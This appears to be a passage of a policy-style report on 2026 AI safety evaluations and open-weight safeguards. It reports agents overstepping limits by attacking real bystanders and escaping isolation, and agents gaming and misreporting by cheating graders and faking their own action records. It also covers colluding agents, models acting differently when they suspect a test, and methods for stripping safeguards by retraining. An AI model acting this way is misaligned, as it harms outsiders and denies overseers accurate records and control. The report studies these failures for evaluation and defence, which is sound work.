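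AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. According to Bot Mutiny, it acknowledged that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". But nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack bystanders. In its reasoning, the model called them "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

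The institute published its findings on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026). In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a new test to find out whether the attack was a one-off, and replayed the incident with details changed to find out why it happened.

### A test from start to finish

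The researchers first chose one behaviour to look for: attacking someone outside the exercise to complete a task. A narrow choice makes grading practical, because it is easier to check whether an agent tried to send malicious code to an outsider than to decide whether the agent was "safe". AISI has tested for other behaviours in the same way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for coding agents that sabotage safety research inside an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They confirmed no cases in four models, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research, which gave them less opportunity to sabotage it.

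To create situations in which the behaviour might occur, the researchers used software to write 100 descriptions of cybersecurity challenges, each with a target that the agent was allowed to attack. The agent started every challenge with notes saying that earlier attempts had failed. In practice, agents often reach this point in long tasks, and the failures give them a reason to look for another way in.

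The challenges used simulated networks. When the agent issued a command, a second model, Anthropic's Opus 5, wrote the output that a real computer might have returned, so the agent could "visit" a website or "contact" a stranger without anything leaving the test. AISI ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. A new simulated scenario needs only a written description, whereas a working imitation of a company's network can take weeks to build. However, the simulator's output has to stay consistent for up to 200 turns, and one impossible detail can reveal the simulation.

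The researchers then ran eight models through all 100 scenarios, repeating each scenario two to five times, with the hacking safeguards off. They recorded every action and each model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Opus 5 graded the records by how far each agent had gone. Merely investigating an outsider did no harm, and the most serious stage was trying to deliver malicious code. The table shows the share of runs that reached that stage and the main reason in each model's chain of thought for stopping short of it.

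| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
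| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models, from two companies, attempted the same thing as in the July attack at least once, so that attack was clearly not a freak event. The reasons in the last column matter as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked likely to fail, so a more capable model with the same reasoning might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it reasoned at such length that it filled its memory before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

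Opus 5 simulated the environments and graded the results, but it was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness in the design. Repeating the tests with a different simulator and grader would show whether this affected the results.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the models had recognised that they were being tested. They searched each chain of thought for signs of suspicion, and afterwards asked the model an open-ended question about the purpose of the exercise.

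### Replaying the incident with details changed

These percentages don't explain why Mythos 5 attacked. It might have sincerely mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, in which case better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this using compaction, the process of condensing an agent's record into a summary, which had gone wrong in the OpenClaw email incident. They edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns in a simulation.

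The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They ran each model 25 times with no additions, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

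With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But even with all 16, it carried on attacking in every run, so a simple misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. Those three attacks are worrying, but the result suggests that the model responds far more reliably to a direct order than to facts that should lead it to the same conclusion. With so few runs, the true attack rate under a prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%. Operators also normally put such rules in the agent's instructions, which it might follow more closely than its notes.

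Five of the other models, including Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

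The models often gave poor arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the year, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the actual year.

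All of these mistakes favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which let the model finish its task. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards completed tasks also rewards convenient beliefs. The evidence of bias is strong, but the evidence about its cause is indirect because AISI doesn't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

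This kind of reasoning is a problem for Huang's proposal to have AI monitor AI. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues noted Anthropic's conclusion that its monitoring software would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason.

Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the studies differ on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

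The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In AISI's test, attempted deliveries fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate Anthropic simulation, described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% to about 30%. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither percentage predicts how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic gave the same warning about its own figures.

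### When a model suspects a test

The main objection to all such tests is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. It may behave well only because it has recognised the test. It may also behave badly because it thinks the people in the test are fictional, and do things to them that it would never do to real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of suspicion. One is that the environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the outputs it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. Its 32% in the table may differ from its rate in a real challenge.

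Some models also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested, not just their hacking skills. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models, which were the ones that behaved well, raised the possibility much more often, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement in behaviour is real.

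According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. These figures depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they could easily miss suspicions it doesn't write down.

One reply to the objection is that bad behaviour in a simulation still counts. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its staff's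 ordinary use. If agents make this mistake in real work, a harmful act under the same mistake in a test is a valid warning. The attacks in AISI's test also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the victims were real.

Another approach is to make tests more realistic. Replaying a real incident helps because most of the details actually happened. AISI is also working on better simulations. But models are getting better at spotting flaws in tests, so more realism may only postpone the problem.

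Researchers who have a model's parameters can take a more direct approach. They look for the pattern in its internal numbers that corresponds to suspecting a test, suppress it, and rerun the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour. Suppressing the pattern may disturb other parts of the model's processing, so the altered model is an imperfect guide to the original. Even so, researchers can use the method to test the objection instead of just estimating how serious it might be, and outsiders can apply it to open-weight models.

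The Institute for Security and Technology instead argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main way of keeping control, and that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. It is harder for a model to dismiss a real task as a test when most of its tasks are real. But monitoring finds a problem only after the agent has started to cause it, and the justifications Mythos 5 generated for its own behaviour can also mislead a monitor.

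The objection therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. Mythos 5's 60% is fairly solid evidence of a problem, particularly because the model rarely suspected that its conduct was being tested. Opus 5.5's 0% is encouraging, but it would be much stronger evidence if the model had shown no sign of recognising the test.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

A different kind of suspicion helped cause the largest known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

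OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

The agents' misbehaviour began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They had read that the scoring software would check their methods, so they tried to deceive it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its peak, 97 appeared to be looking for information about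 the scoring.

OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked outputs. The faked outputs that METR found were all small, obvious trials. They are still a serious problem for anyone who tests agents, because graders rely on the records to find out what an agent did.

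METR's investigators could read what the agents had done but couldn't replay it, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of them. They therefore had no equivalent of AISI's 16 additions, and their account of the agents' motives depends on the agents' own reasoning. Because there was far too much text for three people to read, they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR said that this had not hidden anything important to its conclusions.

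The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Before the investigation began, METR had called for inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and such inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's findings already suggest that people who design tests should make sure that every task is possible, that agents can't reach one another, and that the record is stored where the agents can't touch it.

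### How many runs are enough

Even if a test is realistic and the agents are properly isolated, a small number of runs says little about rare failures. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of all runs. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately:

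*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, but its failure rate in those scenarios could still be as high as 1%. If a company gave an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 attempted attacks daily. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, as with the hospital robot. If one run failed, it would take about 47,000 runs.

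Running a test thousands of times can be expensive. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a test of whether agents could take over AISI's hardest simulated company network. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, 30,000 runs to measure one behaviour in one model would cost about $5 million, a tenth of what Nvidia has promised each year. The total could be higher, because a few very long runs can raise the average well above the median.

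The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If a model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, those runs give little more information than 100 independent ones, and the bound rises towards 3%. OpenAI's agents were even less independent once they had begun to share ideas. However many runs there are, they don't test behaviour in situations that the scenarios leave out.

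Researchers can use less computing by starting each run just before the risky moment, as AISI did in its replays, so that the agent takes 50 turns instead of hundreds. They can also search for the scenarios most likely to cause a failure. This finds problems with far fewer runs, but the resulting failure rate no longer describes ordinary use.

Testing an agent takes computing to simulate the replies it receives as well as to run the agent itself. AISI's new test comprised 3,300 runs, including 200 used only to study the models' reasoning. If most runs used their full allowance, the agents took roughly half a million turns, and Opus 5 had to simulate the replies. The replays added 2,250 shorter runs. Explaining behaviour multiplies the computing needed, because each change of condition requires its own set of runs. With 25 runs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage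 points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many runs.

A person, or more often another model, then has to read the results. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in six days, or roughly $300 per agent record, which is more than it cost to run GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's network. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

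### Closed models and the dispute over access

All eight models in AISI's new test are closed, so nobody could run them on GPUs donated by Nvidia. Buying access from Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't be enough for a university to repeat the study, because AISI had the hacking safeguards switched off and could read each model's full chain of thought. Ordinary customers usually get a summary at most. Both arrangements require the developer's cooperation, and in September 2026 it became clear that they might also depend on the US government.

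Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month without letting AISI test it first. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported that the decision caused concern within the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in much the same way and AISI had still tested it, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the change.

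An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and defended the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies". Politico described a request, which Anthropic appeared to be following, though some later coverage called it a ban.

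There is a reasonable case for the American position. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and AISI had just had an incident in which agents escaped the intended limits of a test. A short delay would also have done little harm if AISI had still received each model before its release.

The setback for safety testing was still considerable, because before release a developer can retrain a model or strengthen its safeguards in response to what testers find. Ticong noted that Anthropic had worked with AISI in this way, sharing models at several stages of development and changing its defences as a result. With Mythos 5.1, AISI could not check before release whether Anthropic had corrected the behaviour the institute had discovered only weeks earlier.

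On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), presented this as a sign that the US was softening its attitude to international work on AI safety. Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately confirmed the reversal.

Later events support the report. Within two weeks, AISI confirmed pre-release tests with OpenAI and other developers. Its study of the July incident includes Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had provided that model after all. In December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, again tested with the safeguards off. That model had been on sale since November, so the results alone don't show that AISI had it before the public did. Access remains voluntary, and another request from Washington could interrupt it again.

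### What donated chips can test

University researchers can use Nvidia's computing to test open-weight models and models they train themselves without needing permission from a developer or government. Nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could deactivate the model that METR was investigating.

Large numbers of runs also become affordable. Suppose eight H100s, working on many runs at once, generate a total of 2,000 tokens a second, and each run takes 200,000 tokens. Then 30,000 runs would take about five weeks and 6,700 GPU-hours, worth about $18,000 at October's price. Using a similar model to simulate the environment would roughly double the GPU-hours and the cost. The tasks would be shorter than AISI's network test and the agent less capable, but a group with a modest allocation could look for failures that occur once in 10,000 runs.

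The most valuable experiment may be to vary how a model is trained, which AISI couldn't do with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that rewarding completed tasks had taught the model to believe whatever was convenient. To test this, a university group could train two copies of an open-weight model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for finishing and penalising the other for breaking the rules along the way. It could then put both copies in a situation like the July incident and compare how often they attacked and how often they made excuses. The result might not apply to the largest closed models, but it would give their developers a specific cause to look for.

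## Building safeguards into open-weight models

An open-weight release is permanent, which protects a university's experiments but also means the developer can't take the model away from someone who misuses it. Nvidia's pledge covers the security of open models, a field in which British researchers were already prominent. In the best-known study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data and tested how well the model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject. The team came from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and included Yarin Gal, who has since joined SOFAIR.

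### What a developer loses at release

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and replace a faulty model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up all of these controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. It can publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to install it will benefit. It also can't undo the release, whereas a developer that keeps its model closed can still open it later. If Claude Mythos 5 had been open-weight, for example, anyone could have kept running it after Anthropic released the better-behaved Mythos 5.1.

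Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues noted that companies can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data. In a blog post with the same title as its *Deep Ignorance* study, EleutherAI argued that refusal training and input filters could only plausibly work where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

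The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may therefore soon appear in an open one, without the filters and monitoring that the closed model's developer uses.

### Changing a finished model

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Researchers use two collections of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on subjects the model should still know. They train the model further so that its internal numbers become uninformative when it processes the first collection but stay the same when it processes the second. The resulting model does badly on questions about the dangerous subject and almost as well as before on everything else.

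Knowledge removed from a model by unlearning usually comes back after a little retraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) concluded from earlier studies that it is extremely hard to remove an ability once a model has acquired it. Unlearning seems mostly to block the model's access to what it knows, and further training restores that access much faster than it could teach the subject from scratch.

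Other methods train the model in advance to withstand harmful retraining. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a 2024 method, researchers repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, measure how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjust the original parameters so that less would return next time. Ideally, the model remains as useful as before but becomes much harder to retrain for harm.

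TAR needs a lot of computing because its training includes many simulated attacks, and it may not prepare the model for attacks unlike the simulated ones. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, still describes TAR and unlearning as promising but early-stage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and several hundred steps take very little computing.

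### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They used a harmless stand-in for it, general knowledge of virology and laboratory methods that is related to biological weapons but doesn't explain how to make one. Their filter had two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted subject, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Software then searched every training document for them and flagged any document that contained at least two. This cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set without using a GPU.
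2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed a document if the estimate was above about 1%.

The second stage was meant to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. In one test, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. That share would probably be higher in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are much rarer.

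The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For some models, they filtered the data with the blocklist alone and discarded everything it flagged. For others, they used both filtering stages for some or all of the training. Using both stages throughout added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

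The researchers tested the models' knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model was given each question with four possible answers. The researchers had first removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In the second test, the model was given only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it rated most likely. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

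| Filter | Unwanted knowledge, choices shown | Unwanted knowledge, choices hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden. Their higher scores with the choices shown may reflect some remaining knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers. The filters did not clearly harm general ability, and the small improvements in the last two rows could easily be chance. But these models were weak even by 2025 standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had enough biology knowledge for the experiment.

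### How well the filtered models held up

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It worked about as well as filtering before retraining. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge they lacked. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, while the filter's effect would probably survive.

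Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about a text on a subject removed from their training data. This is a serious limitation for agents, which can often search for the missing information. The researchers argued that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so if an agent can find, combine and apply information from many sources.

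Circuit breaking also disrupted the model's use of dangerous text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the dangerous text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on deliberately false biology. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and so better at guessing.

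Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent much of the agent misbehaviour seen in 2026. Mythos 5 attacked a bystander because it was willing to, and that willingness does not come from a particular set of documents that could be filtered out. Filtering could make an agent worse at hacking, but it might also make it worse at finding and repairing security flaws.

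### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the unwanted subject. In a biography with one paragraph about an illness, for example, their method hides only the medical words. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

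Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With filtered documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The researchers also tested the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

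Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the removed documents to use. In ordinary training, software calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the model's error fastest, and moves the parameters the other way. After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that deliberately made the model worse at predicting a medical document. In simplified form:

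ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − *r* × gradient

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + *c* × *r* × gradient

Here *r* is the size of an ordinary step, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The value of *c* was 5 in most of the main experiments and 3 for the largest model.

They then measured how much retraining each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed three times as much retraining as a model with filtering alone. At about a billion parameters, it needed 20 times as much. Adding a standard unlearning method to the filtered model instead increased the retraining needed by less than half. The trade-off was some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

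However, the number is still small after a twentyfold increase. The largest suppressed model needed about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount in its original training, and every method eventually failed. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", but the studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to imitate the wording of medical papers much sooner than it can learn enough facts to answer questions about them.

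Another drawback of filtering is that legitimate users lose the knowledge too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that addresses this by directing each sensitive subject into a separate module during training. Removing a module produces roughly the same model as filtering out that subject would. In principle, a developer could publish the model without its virology module and keep the complete version for approved researchers. Providing five versions this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

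### The dispute over durability

The main challenge to filtering came from AISI and Oxford themselves. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models to design and analyse proteins, and developers usually publish the parameters. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

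Filtering reduced performance mainly on viral proteins. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models made about 36% of that improvement on viral proteins and 99% on other proteins. But further training on the withheld data restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80, even for the largest model.

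Maiwald and colleagues extended the criticism to "Deep Ignorance", estimating that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse its filter for less than $100. An Oxford press release had presented the safeguard as much stronger, quoting Stephen Casper of AISI as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training (University of Oxford, 2025). "Deep Ignorance" was more careful, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much and that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands.

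The two teams agree on most of the facts and differ largely on how hard it is to get the data that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting this data to be an attacker's main obstacle. The harmless datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect and check. For protein models, however, most of the relevant data is already public. Filtering therefore offers much more protection where the knowledge is scarce or needs experts to assemble it than where anyone can download it.

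In the protein study, the computing needed to restore the lost ability rose at least 30-fold as model size increased 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, reversing the filter in a much larger model might take a lot of computing. But the researchers trained each model only once, and 3 billion parameters is small compared with the trillion in an open model Z.AI has already released.

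Filtering is clearly the best method researchers have tested against retraining, and it costs developers little. It would hinder a careless user or an amateur without the right data. On present evidence, developers shouldn't rely on it to stop a competent group that has the data, especially if the model can search the web.

### Assessing a model before release

Because no safeguard is reliable, a developer also needs to know how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. The usual evaluation tests the model in the form the developer plans to release. For an open-weight model, a specialist team should also retrain a copy, in secure conditions, to make it as capable as possible in a dangerous subject. The team then measures the copy's abilities against a limit set in advance. If the copy exceeds the limit, the developer can withhold the model or release it only as a closed service.

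OpenAI ran this kind of test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other leading open-weight model with published results from a pre-release test of this kind, and little shared software for running such tests.

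Tse and colleagues argued that the limits should be stricter for open models, because the developer can't add protection afterwards. They also considered where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. They left out the risk of losing control of AI because, they said, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That exclusion seems too generous to open models. If an open-weight agent turned out to evade its users' control, the developer could neither withdraw it nor make anyone install a correction, as Tse and colleagues acknowledged for other flaws.

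A good result before release is also only a lower bound on the danger, because another team might retrain the model more skilfully, or better tools or data might appear later. The developer of a closed model can respond by changing the safeguards, but the original assessment of an open model has to remain right for as long as people use it.

### Whether open release helps or harms safety

Open release makes safety research easier to do and repeat, and lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues added that defenders can run open models on their own computers to search their software for weaknesses, and that wider access prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

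*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models misses the real problem, because retraining can also remove a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets customers fine-tune it. A ban on publishing parameters would therefore block only one route to removing safeguards. This is correct, but the problem is less serious with a closed model because its developer can inspect the customer's training data, test the retrained model and shut it down.

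The case against open release is that it's permanent and hard to monitor. One skilled group can remove the safeguards and share the result with many people who couldn't have done it themselves. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, which limits this risk for now but will limit it less as hardware improves.

The risk of publishing a model's weights depends largely on what the model would add to what people can already do. Publishing a model that is well behind the existing open ones adds almost no risk and is useful to researchers. No safeguard described here is strong enough to make it safe to publish the first model able to give real help with a biological weapon.

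### What a fair test costs

Safeguards applied during training are expensive to test. To measure the effect of filtering training data, researchers need two models with the same architecture and amount of training, one trained with the filter and one without. They can't take a finished model and remove what it learned from particular documents, because unlearning is still an unsolved problem.

The figures in "Deep Ignorance" allow a rough estimate. One complete training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours on H100s, or five days on 128 of them. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released imply four main training runs, which they continued in eight different ways:

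| Part of the study | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, 500 billion tokens | 4 | 14,200 | 56,800 |
| Final training, 50 billion tokens | 8 | 1,420 | 11,400 |
| Filtering the data | 1 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| **Total** | | | **71,100** |

That would cost about $195,000 at October's price of $2.74 an hour. A university group with eight H100s would have to run them day and night for a year. The actual contract for the training runs was higher, at $476,000, perhaps because of trial runs and a higher price per hour. The project also used GPUs donated by CoreWeave to develop the filter and free computing time on Isambard-AI to test resistance.

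Even that study didn't repeat its training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Neither did Maiwald and colleagues, who cited the expense, or Glarou and Jaggi. A more convincing study might train four models three times each: one unfiltered, one with filtered documents, one with filtered tokens, and one with suppression as well. At the size used in "Deep Ignorance", those 12 runs would take about 188,000 GPU-hours and cost $514,000. Few university groups could afford that, but it is about 1% of the computing Nvidia has promised each year.

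Testing the finished models takes much less computing than training them. In "Deep Ignorance", each attempt to retrain a model took roughly 10 GPU-hours, while creating one took more than 15,000. If one team used the donated computing to train a matched set of models and published them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs, dozens of smaller groups could look for weaknesses in the safeguards. SOFAIR could also train a filtered and an unfiltered version of each open model it designs.

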